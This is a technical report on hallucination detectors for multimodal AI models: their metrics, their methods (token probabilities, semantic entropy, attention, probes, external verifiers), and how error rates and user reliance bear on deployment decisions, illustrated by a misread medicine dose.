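# Hallucination detection in multimodal models: what it can and cannot support in decisions to deploy

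## Multimodal hallucinations, detectors and reliance

The multimodal models in this report are AI systems that take images, audio or video as well as text, and answer in text. People use them to describe photographs, read labels and interpret medical scans. These models sometimes make statements that have no basis in the input, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's answer, or parts of it, is to be hallucinated.

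When a blind user photographs a medicine box and asks for the dose, the model may answer "8mg" when the label reads "6mg". Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, give this confusion of figures as a typical misreading. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people in ordinary use for two weeks each in late 2024 and found similar errors in medication doses, such as 100mg confused with 200mg. Users catch some mistakes. A respondent in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) noticed a wrong medicine name because they had never had that drug, but a misread number on a familiar box offers no such clue.

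A detector might flag the "8mg", and the app could then withhold the answer or warn the user. The detector might also miss the error, and the user might assume the dose is right because no warning appeared. How much an operator should rely on a detector when deciding whether to release, restrict or trust a model depends on how often it catches or misses errors, and on what people do in each case.

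### Why fluent text departs from the image

Most of the evidence concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its content. An interface, often a small trained layer, converts those numbers into the form in which a language model takes in words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the converted image, the user's question and the answer so far. Some designs drop the separate encoder and feed image patches to the language model more directly.

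No step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the picture. The image and the patterns that the language model learned from text both make some words more probable, and they can favor different words. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes two causes of error that earlier work had separated. Strong expectations from language can override what the image shows, or the visual side of the model can misinterpret the image. Either could produce the misread dose. Both "6mg" and "8mg" are ordinary text on a medicine box, so the patterns learned from text do little to make the wrong one less probable.

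Training adds to the problem. Bai and colleagues note that paired images and text are far scarcer than text alone, and that pairs collected from the web are often inaccurate or mismatched. The example conversations used in later training also rarely contained a "no", and models of that period tended to answer "yes" to whatever a user asked. Liu and colleagues report a further argument from learning theory that if training grades answers only as right or wrong, guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. The app in the diary study, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave confident-sounding answers even when the text in the photograph was unreadable, which fits that argument.

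### What counts as a hallucination

For *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,000 unedited answers from six VLMs to 1,500 questions about images. The collection includes examples of most of the common errors. One is an invented object. A question asked whether the lion near the trees was standing or lying down, and a model answered that it was lying down, though the picture showed antelopes and no lion. Three models counted eight, five and four seahorses in another picture, so at least two of them miscounted. Different models read three letters on a dinosaur's neck as "TRO", "TRD" and "ITR", so at least two misread them. The annotators' instructions give an example of a wrong attribute, in which an answer describes a white dog as black.

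With recordings, models can also make errors about time. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides video hallucinations into distortions of what happens and fabrications of content. A model fabricates content if it reports a dog running through a clip that has no dog in it. The equivalent for audio would be a summary that mentions a doorbell when none rang.

All of these answers contradict the input. An answer can also be false about the world. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) call a mismatch with the input a faithfulness hallucination and a conflict with established knowledge a factuality hallucination, such as identifying the Louvre in Paris as the Egyptian pyramids. If a poster in a photograph names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model reads the poster out correctly, the answer is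 faithful to the image but repeats a falsehood. A detector that checks only against the image will probably not flag it.

Liu and colleagues argue that labelling a hallucination requires first deciding what counts as true. Their definition uses a reference world *W* (a photograph, a database or the real world), a view *V* of the part of *W* that is relevant and available to the model, and a policy *P* for resolving conflicts between sources. Given these, a truth function marks each claim in the answer as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is marked false.

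Under that rule, an unverifiable claim is not a hallucination. Shi and colleagues use a wider definition that also counts content the image does not support. In an answer about the flavour of a cake in a photograph, they mark the word "chocolate" as a hallucination, whereas Liu and colleagues' rule might label it "unknown". The wider definition applies here because acting on a dose that the image does not support is about as dangerous as acting on one that it contradicts. The choice of definition matters when comparing published hallucination rates, which may count different things.

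Neither definition covers omissions. Chen, Iyer and Pavel count it as an error when an image description of a medicine leaves out the warning label. Every word in such a description may be true, which would leave a detector that scores only those words with nothing to flag.

### What a detector measures

A detector takes the image, the prompt and the model's response, and returns a score for the whole answer, each claim or each word. Some detectors also use the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. A detector in service does not have the correct answer, whereas in ordinary benchmark testing the tester knows the correct answers and uses them to measure a model's average performance. Even having the correct answer would not be enough to catch every hallucination, because a response can answer the question correctly and still invent a detail elsewhere. When Shi and colleagues gave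 their own detector the reference answers, its F1 (a measure explained below) rose only from 70% to 74%.

A detector turns scores into decisions by flagging whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose the model describes the medicine box as "an unopened blue box of 20 tablets, 8mg each". The box is open and the dose is 6mg, but the colour and the number of tablets are right. The detector gives "8mg" a score of 0.9, "20" a score of 0.6, "unopened" 0.4 and "blue" 0.1. The table shows which of these four words it flags at three thresholds.

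| Threshold | Words flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | "8mg" | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5 | "8mg", "20" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | "8mg", "20", "unopened" | 100% | 50% | 80% |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags "8mg" but misses "unopened", so its sensitivity is one in two. Specificity is the share of sound statements that the detector does not flag. At 0.7, it flags neither "20" nor "blue".

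F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of missed hallucinations. At a threshold of 0.3, there are two correct flags, one false flag and no misses, so F1 is 4/5, or 80%.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, the detector ranks three of the four such pairs correctly ("unopened" scores below "20"), for an AUROC of 0.75.

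The same detector can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on another. Shi and colleagues' detector, a large VLM trained to score individual words, reached an average AUROC of 96% and an average F1 of 70% on answers from five models. The gap arises largely because hallucinated words are rare, at 8.5% of the benchmark's words. If 85 of 1,000 words are hallucinated, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 68 of them but also flags about 46 of the 915 sound words. About four in ten flags are therefore false, and F1 is 68%. Accuracy would hide this, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 91.5% accurate.

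The unit of scoring matters as much as the measure. In the same benchmark, 57% of the answers contain at least one hallucinated word, so hallucinations are common when whole answers are scored but rare when individual words are. Word-level scoring also penalizes partial matches. If the annotators marked all of "in front of" as wrong and the detector flags only "front", it gets one hit and two misses, although a user would probably find the warning just as useful.

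### Trust, reliance and automation bias

None of these measures describes what a person does with a flag. Research on human use of AI advice separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as a user's belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as behavior seen in whether the user accepts or rejects a particular piece of advice. A person can distrust a system and still rely on it. For example, a blind user alone with a medicine box may have no better option. People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

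Users' trust is also a poor guide to correctness. Participants in the diary study rated the app's output 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average, yet 22% of its responses to answerable follow-up questions contained false information. Low ratings typically came when someone could check the output immediately, as when a friend saw mould on a cheese that the app had described as mould-free. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had told participants not to make critical decisions based on the AI alone, so the ratings show how much participants trusted the app, but not how often they acted on a wrong answer.

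Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Reliance is judged case by case, so a good average is not enough. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will usually do well, but has shown no ability to tell bad answers from good ones. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them tested novices, so we know less about experts such as pharmacists or radiologists.

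One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. Fluent prose encourages this bias because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, language models produce fabrications in the same confident style as facts. A detector may encourage it too. A person who would have asked a neighbour to check the dose may not bother if the app has a warning system and no warning appears. To tell whether a detector improves reliance, evaluators need to study how people respond to it as well as measure its F1.

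### Four uses of a detector

Operators can use a detector to compare models before release, withhold answers, warn users, or monitor a system after deployment. The same detector error causes different harm in each use.

To compare models before release, a developer can run them on the same images and count the hallucinations a detector flags. Users don't see these outputs, so the detector's errors do harm by leading the developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose one model hallucinates 10% of its words and another 5%, and the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the earlier example. Per 1,000 words, it flags 125 in the first model's output and about 88 in the second's. This ranks the models correctly but shrinks a twofold difference in hallucination rate to a ratio of 1.4. If the detector caught only 40% of the first model's hallucinations, however, it would flag only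 85 of that model's words, and the developer would release the worse model.

So a comparison needs a detector that errs at similar rates on every candidate. Shi and colleagues' results are partly reassuring, because their detector's AUROC stayed between 95% and 97% across all six models. F1 varied much more, from 64% to 79%, probably in large part because some models hallucinate less than others. But a detector with a similar AUROC on every model can still differ in sensitivity between models at the shared threshold used to produce the counts.

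If the operator withholds flagged answers, the detector acts as a gate between the model and the user. A missed hallucination reaches the user with the operator's apparent approval. A false flag blocks a correct answer, which leaves the user with the medicine box without a dose. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) shows the loss of correct answers in a phone-based reader with a similar gate, a minimum confidence in the text recognition. A redesign raised the share of medications recovered from 8% to 67% with no unsafe output, and the confidence gate was then the main remaining limit. The amount withheld also depends on the unit of scoring. On the HalluWord questions, an operator who withheld every answer containing a hallucinated word would suppress more than half of all answers, even with a perfect detector.

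A warning leaves the answer in place and lets the user decide what to do. False warnings waste time and, if they are frequent, teach people to ignore the true ones. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a prescription-checking app for rural Bangladesh that had this problem, although it is not a hallucination detector. The app matched the name of a syrup, "Napa", to a morphine product and issued three false warnings about morphine interactions. Many of its other warnings concerned unimportant pairs of drugs. The app also asked a person to confirm doubtful readings. That person, an author of the study with every reason to be careful, rejected 18 of 28 suggestions but accepted dantrolene, a muscle relaxant, where the prescription had ketorolac, a painkiller. A missed warning does harm through automation bias, when users trust the system instead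 of checking for themselves. The app partly guarded against this by not displaying "Good to go" if it could not read a line.

After release, an operator can run the detector on live answers and track the share it flags. But a change in the detector's accuracy can look like a change in the model, or hide one. If users begin to send blurrier photographs and the detector misses more errors on them, the flag rate can stay flat while hallucinations increase, and the operator leaves a deteriorating system in service. If the detector instead raises more false flags on the new photographs, the operator may restrict a model that is no worse than before. Live traffic has no reference answers, so the operator can tell these cases apart only by having people check a sample.

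Replacing the model behind the app poses a similar problem. Shi and colleagues tested their detector on a VLM whose labelled answers had been left out of the detector's training. F1 was 65%, against 70% on the five familiar models. The drop is modest, but the new model answered the same questions about the same images as the others, whereas an operator can expect the public's questions and images to vary more.

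## How hallucination detectors work

Shi and colleagues' detector is a separate VLM that reads the image and the finished answer. Most other detectors use a signal from the model that wrote the answer: the probabilities it assigned to its words, the variation in its answers when the question is repeated, or the numbers it computed internally. Such a signal is useful only if it tends to differ between hallucinated and sound statements, and a detector built on it will miss any hallucination that leaves the signal unchanged. Each kind of detector could catch or miss the error on the medicine box, where the label reads "6mg" and the model answers "8mg".

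### Token probabilities

At each step of writing, a VLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. The simplest detectors use these probabilities directly. One score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the token that the software picked:

NLL = −ln p(token | image, prompt, answer so far)

Suppose that after "The dose is", the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6, "6" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. The NLL of "8" is then 0.51. If the model had given "8" a probability of 0.99, the NLL would be only 0.01. Another common score is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens *v* that could come next:

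H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

In the example, the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability. It does not depend on which token the software picks, whereas NLL is higher when the software picks an improbable token.

To score a whole sentence, a detector can add up the negative log-likelihoods of its tokens, but longer sentences then look riskier. Researchers often take the average per token instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has had some practical success but little theoretical justification.

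Both scores rely on a model spreading its probability across tokens when its evidence is weak. But probability also spreads for harmless reasons. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, yet a model that splits its probability between them has a higher entropy at the first word. The opposite failure is more dangerous, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong token. If it gives "8" a probability of 0.99, neither score will flag the misread dose. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VLMs as overconfident, particularly after training on human ratings of answers.

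An operator can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This requires only text, but Huang, Liu and colleagues point out that models do not always follow the instruction. They also cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is broadly similar to the confidence in its output probabilities. If so, asking will miss many of the same errors as checking those probabilities.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

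Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about phrasing. They worked with text-only models and aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

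The procedure starts by asking the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on. The software then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "8mg" and "The dose is 8 milligrams" do. A language model makes that judgement. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the sorting as a greedy procedure, in which each answer joins an existing group if it matches a member and otherwise starts a new one. The last step computes the entropy over the groups *C*:

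SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The full version calculates P(C) from the probabilities of the token sequences in each group. A discrete version uses the share of sampled answers that fall in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose seven of ten answers give the dose as 8 mg and three give it as 6 mg. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats. An even split between the two doses would give 0.69, and ten different doses would give 2.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator would flag the question and catch the error.

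The score applies to the question, not to any particular answer. If seven answers had given the correct 6 mg and three the wrong 8 mg, the semantic entropy would also be 0.61, and the operator would withhold a correct answer.

Now suppose that all ten answers give 8 mg. They form one group with a probability of 1, so the score is zero, the lowest possible risk. The method assumes that a model without good evidence will give varying answers, so it misses any error that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from what they claim to detect.

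Consistent errors are a particular problem with images, because the visual side of a model can misinterpret a picture the same way every time. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a VLM is asked about a picture of a bag and answers "pouch" at every attempt. They also examined wrong answers that one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, gave to questions about ambiguous images. Semantic entropy was high when the model's internal representation of the image was uncertain, but it stayed low when the representation was definite, even though the answers were still wrong.

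A possible remedy is to vary the input as well as the sampling. *VL-Uncertainty* (2024) blurs the image to different degrees and rewords the question before grouping the answers. Huy and colleagues argue that the rewording then influences the grouping much more than the image changes do. They combined every rewording with every altered image and grouped the resulting answers. With Qwen2.5-VL, the most common rewording in a group accounted for 54% of its answers on average, and the most common altered image for 39%, though these shares also depend on how many rewordings and images they used. Their own method alters only the image and measures how far apart the groups of answers are in meaning.

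Altering the image works only if the altered version still supports the same answer. A bus is still recognizable when slightly blurred, but blurring the small print on a medicine box may erase the difference between a 6 and an 8. The model's answers would then vary because of the blur, even if it had read the original correctly. If the model instead makes the same misreading in every version, its answers don't vary, so the score is zero even though they are wrong.

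Grouping can fail too. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1 October 1998" while others gave only "1998". The software put them in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Omitting the day and month is harmless here, but a similar omission may matter for other questions, such as when an answer about a dose leaves out the unit.

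Long answers need extra steps because two descriptions of the same photograph may differ only in what they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into claims and have a model write questions to which each claim could be the answer. They then sample three new answers per question and average the entropies. A description of the medicine box with four claims and two questions per claim would need 24 extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation needed for semantic entropy with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from assumptions about how meanings are distributed and updates them with the samples.

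### Attention and similarity inside the model

Token probabilities and repeated answers are black-box signals, because they come from what the model outputs. White-box detectors use the internal states that the model computes while writing. A customer who can access a model only through a programming interface cannot use white-box detectors, because the interface returns text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not internal states. The customer also cannot recompute those states without the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it.

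Running the same answer through an open model would not solve this, because it would produce that model's internal states, not those behind the answer. The provider could run a white-box detector and return its score, but the customer could not check how the provider computed it. Even access to token probabilities depends on the provider. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, so they devised the discrete version of semantic entropy.

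Operators who host an open model can read all of its internal values. Several white-box methods use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. The model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every new token, each head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the image patches, the prompt and the answer so far. The head takes more information from positions with higher weights.

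Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, add up the weights on image patches. Their summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) averages this share over the *H* heads in a layer and adds the averages for layers 5 to 18:

SVAR = (1/H) Σ(layers 5–18) Σ(heads) [attention from the new token to all image patches]

With 14 layers, the score can range from 0 to 14. If the heads give the image 30% of their attention on average, SVAR is 4.2, and at 10% it is 1.4. A low score suggests an invented object. To develop this measure, Jiang and colleagues had a VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B, describe 2,000 photographs. They compared 4,397 words for real objects with 1,842 for invented ones, and found that the heads in those layers gave the image markedly less attention for the invented ones. In one street scene, the heads gave the image more attention for "bus" and "car",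 which were real, than for "people" and "fire hydrant", which were invented.

The prelim attention score (PAS) starts from the other side. A model that has already mentioned a table and cups may add a bottle because those words often occur together. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, express this idea as the information that the image adds to the prediction of the next token:

information from the image = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | text so far, image)

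If the entropy is 2.0 nats without the image and 0.5 with it, the image contributes 1.5 nats. If the entropy only falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the model is mostly continuing its own text, and the next object is suspect. Estimating the entropy without the image means running the model again with many other images and averaging. On a dataset with 80 kinds of object, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues used 80 of them. PAS replaces all this with a sum of attention weights in the model's first layer:

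PAS = (1/H) Σ(heads) [attention from the new token to all earlier tokens of the answer]

Here a high score suggests a hallucination. The shortcut had an average AUROC of 85%, compared with 75% for the difference in entropy it stands in for. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the direct estimate of that difference was noisy because it averaged over a limited set of other images.

Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to earlier text leaves less for the image and the prompt. SVAR and PAS therefore partly measure the same thing. *HALMES* (2026) combines them by dividing attention to generated text by attention to the image.

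If the model's whole answer is "8mg", the PAS formula gives its first token a score of zero whatever the image shows, because that token has no earlier answer text to attend to. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that position alone can raise the score, since later words have more text before them. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested PAS only on objects in image descriptions and left wrong attributes, wrong relations and question answering to later work.

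More generally, attention measures how much the model draws on the image but gives little evidence of whether it interprets the image correctly. A model may attend closely to the dose on the label and still misread it, in which case SVAR would be high and the detector would not flag the answer.

Other white-box methods compare the content of the image with the word. They use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an internal state from an earlier stage. Applied to an image patch, it gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as if the model had to name that patch. Internal Confidence takes the highest probability that an object's name receives at any patch in any layer. In the form that Chen, Yang and colleagues use, the risk score is

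IC = 1 − max(patches, layers) p(object's name | patch)

If a model mentions a lion and no patch gives "lion" a probability above 0.05, the score is at least 0.95.

*GLSim* (2025) compares the internal state of the word with two other states, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A global term compares the word with the last token of the prompt, which reflects the overall scene. A local term uses the logit lens to find the patches that best match the object, and averages the word's similarity to them. A weight *w* balances the two:

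GLSim score = 1 − [w × global similarity + (1 − w) × local similarity]

The global term can detect an object that does not belong in the scene, and the local term can detect one that fits the scene but is not in it. The answer to a yes/no question names no object, so *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) takes the object from the question and scores that word instead.

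These comparisons depend on the model having represented the image correctly and made the error later, when it wrote the text. If the visual encoder turns an antelope into something close to "lion", the patches will support the invented lion. The same applies to a 6 that the encoder represents as an 8. Chen, Yang and colleagues found results consistent with this in image descriptions, where white-box methods beat token probabilities mainly on objects that the model would also have named without the picture.

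Huang, Liu and colleagues instead look for conflict within the model, treating features from its upper layers as separate pieces of evidence about the next token. Their method draws on Dempster-Shafer theory, an extension of probability in which a piece of evidence can leave some belief unassigned. Suppose one feature supports "6" to degree 0.8, another supports "8" to degree 0.7, and each leaves the rest unassigned. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. High conflict can indicate uncertainty that the final probabilities don't show, but if every feature supports the same wrong number, there is no conflict.

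Researchers call SVAR, PAS and the similarity methods training-free because they use no trained classifier. The methods still have settings to choose, such as which layers to read and where to set the threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues searched for suitable layers on each model, so an operator who changes models will probably need some labelled answers to repeat that search.

### Trained probes

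A probe is a small classifier that learns the difference between hallucinated and sound answers from labelled examples. Its input is a list of numbers *h* from inside the model. In the simplest form, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(hallucination) = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training examples determine the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance which layers or heads matter.

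Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, train probes to predict a hallucination before the model has written a word. The model processes the image and question once, and the method extracts three kinds of internal state:

- the average output of the visual encoder, which reflects the image alone
- the state at the last image token inside the language model, at each of five depths
- the state at the last token of the question, at the same five depths, where the model has combined image and text

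A separate probe with three hidden layers is trained on each. Eight vision-language models answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and a language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

The state at the end of the question was the most informative. In the last layer, it gave an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the eight models, while the visual encoder's output averaged 0.69. So most of the risk seems to depend on what the user asks about the image, not on the image alone. But for the eighth model, FastVLM-7B, this state reached only 0.61 and the last image token did better, so an operator has to find the best place to probe in each model.

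An operator could use such a score to decline a question or send it to a stronger model before generating an answer. Because the score comes before the answer, it applies to the whole answer and cannot mark "8mg" as the wrong part. If the software samples its answers at random, the same internal state precedes "6mg" on one attempt and "8mg" on the next, so HALP gives both the same score. Kogilathota and colleagues also tested the probes on questions from the same six benchmarks used for training. Some of those benchmarks contain deliberately misleading questions, so a probe could score well partly by recognizing a trick question.

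*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token as the model generates it. It collects the output of every attention head in every layer. These outputs contain more information than the attention weights because they include what each head passes on. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, that is about 131,000 numbers per token. A classifier with so many inputs can easily learn accidental patterns in its training data.

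To prevent this, VIB-Probe first compresses the numbers *v* into a short summary *z*, using a method called a variational information bottleneck. An encoder turns *v* into a mean and a variance for each entry of *z*, and a simple classifier predicts the hallucination from *z*. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + β × KL(q(z | v) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, with *y* equal to 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 for a sound one. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the summary's distribution *q* departs from a standard normal distribution N(0, I). If the two are identical, the summary contains nothing about the input. Any information the encoder keeps therefore adds a penalty, set by β, and is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions enough.

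*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trains many simple probes instead of one large one. Each attention head has its own probe, as does the overall state of each layer, which makes 1,056 probes for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each probe uses an average over all the tokens in the answer, so it scores the answer as a whole. The method ranks the probes on held-out examples and keeps the best 30 for heads and the best 10 for layers. It then selects up to 10 of these, each time adding the probe that helps most, and trains a final classifier to weight their scores. The rationale is that different parts of the model may carry signs of different errors, which a single probe would miss.

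All these probes work only if hallucinations leave a recognizable trace in the model's internal states, and if that trace looks the same in use as in the training examples. They miss errors unlike those in training, and errors that were labeled incorrectly. If the language model that supplies the labels marks "8mg" as correct, the probe learns to accept similar misreadings. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simple probe on text-only models, and it performed worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. A new version of the VLM will have different internal states, so the operator may need to label answers and train the probe again.

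### External verifiers

External verifiers check the answer against the image or another source, without using the internal states of the model that wrote it. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced UNIHD, which splits a response into claims that a tool can verify and then checks each one. The tools include object detectors, which locate things in a picture, and text-recognition systems.

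A verifier of this kind would split the medicine box's description, "an unopened blue box of 20 tablets, 8mg each", into four claims: the box is unopened, it is blue, it holds 20 tablets, and each tablet contains 8mg. A text-recognition tool that returns "20 tablets, 6mg" would support the claim about the number of tablets and contradict the one about the dose. Checking whether the box is open would need a different tool, or a model that can answer questions about the picture. The verifier flags every claim that the evidence contradicts.

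This approach can catch errors that the model makes with complete confidence. If all ten sampled answers give 8mg, semantic entropy is zero, but a text-recognition tool that correctly reads "6mg" still exposes the error. The approach works only when the verifier is right where the model is wrong. Glare across the label might cause both to misread the 6 as an 8, and the tool would confirm the wrong dose. A verifier also misses claims that the first step fails to extract and claims for which it has no suitable tool. When the tool is wrong and the model is right, it flags a correct answer.

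The photograph may contain no evidence for or against a claim about the world. If the model adds that the tablets are safe to take with alcohol, a verifier would have to consult a drug reference or search the web. Miyazato and colleagues note that such checks can be accurate but depend heavily on the quality of the outside source.

*ZINA*, by Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, flags errors in image descriptions and proposes corrections. One multimodal model finds the wrong words and assigns each error to one of six types: object, attribute, number, text, relation or fact. A fixed procedure then inserts a tag around each error, so the model does not have to copy out the whole description and risk changing it. A second model reviews each tag in context and suggests a replacement. In the paper's delivery truck example, the system would change "books" to "containers and boxes" and a "red" sign to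 a "blue" one.

Both of ZINA's models receive the image and a reference caption written by a person. Wada and colleagues included the caption because they consider the image alone insufficient for reliable detection and because object detectors and text-recognition tools often make mistakes. The method therefore assumes that a correct description already exists, and it may miss errors in details that the caption leaves out. It suits a developer comparing models on a fixed set of captioned images, but not an app whose user has just photographed a medicine box, since nobody has written a caption for the photo.

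Shi and colleagues' detector is also an external verifier. If it shares the weaknesses of the model it checks, it may accept that model's misreadings as correct.

### Access and cost

The table lists what each detector needs and how much work it adds once it is in service.

| Detector | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| NLL and entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text of repeated answers | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them |
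| SVAR and PAS | Attention weights | Adding up weights |
| Internal Confidence and GLSim | Internal states | Comparing the word with image patches |
| HALP | Internal states, labelled examples | One small classifier, before the answer |
| VIB-Probe | Attention-head outputs, labelled tokens | One small classifier per token |
| EnsemHalDet | Internal states, labelled answers | Up to ten small classifiers and a final one |
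| UNIHD | Image and answer | Splitting the answer into claims and running tools on them |
| ZINA | Image, description and human-written caption | Two stages, each with a 72-billion-parameter model |

White-box scores add little computation, but some need more memory. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured memory use of 16 gigabytes for entropy, 18 for SVAR and PAS, 19 for GLSim and 30 for Internal Confidence. Probes take little computation to train once the labels exist. Kogilathota and colleagues extracted the internal states of all eight models and trained every probe in about ten hours on a single consumer graphics card. Collecting reliable labels for the operator's own images and questions is likely to take more work than training the probes.

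The photo-description app in the diary study ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI does not release the model's weights, so the app's developer could not compute SVAR or train a probe on its internal states. The developer could repeat each question or send the photograph to a text-recognition tool. Generating ten answers instead of one would multiply the cost of generating text roughly tenfold, and a separate tool might make the user wait longer to learn the dose.

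## Theory: from a detector's error rates to a decision

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a detector treats answers whose correctness is already known. An operator instead wants to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, given that the detector has flagged it or left it alone. That probability depends heavily on how common hallucinations are.

### Base rates

Suppose a hospital uses a VLM to draft 1,000 radiology reports, and 50 of them contain a hallucination. (These figures, and those in later examples that build on them, are illustrative.) A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 40 of the 50. With 90% specificity, it also flags 95 of the 950 drafts without a hallucination. So 40 of its 135 flags (30%) are correct. Of the 865 drafts it doesn't flag, 10 (1.2%) contain a hallucination.

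If π is the share of drafts with a hallucination, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, Bayes' rule gives the general formulas:

P(hallucination | flag) = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

P(hallucination | no flag) = (1 − s)π / [(1 − s)π + c(1 − π)]

The table applies them to the same detector at three base rates.

| Drafts with a hallucination, per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged drafts | Error rate of unflagged drafts |
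|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 | 5.3% |

If the model hallucinates in 20% of drafts, an unflagged draft is about as likely to be wrong as an unscreened draft from a model that hallucinates in 5%. If the model hallucinates in only 1% of drafts, more than nine flags in ten are false. The same detector would look far better on a test set in which half the drafts contained a hallucination, because 89% of its flags would be correct.

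When errors are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts are bad and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. About 30% of its flags are correct. Raising sensitivity to 100% increases that share only to 34%, while raising specificity to 99% instead increases it to 81%.

### Adding the reader

A flag removes no error until somebody acts on it. Suppose radiologists check every draft. Without a detector they catch a share *b* of the errors. With one, they catch a share *f* of the flagged errors and a share *u* of the unflagged ones. The share of errors that survives is then

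s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − u)

and flags do harm when this exceeds 1 − b, the share that survives without a detector.

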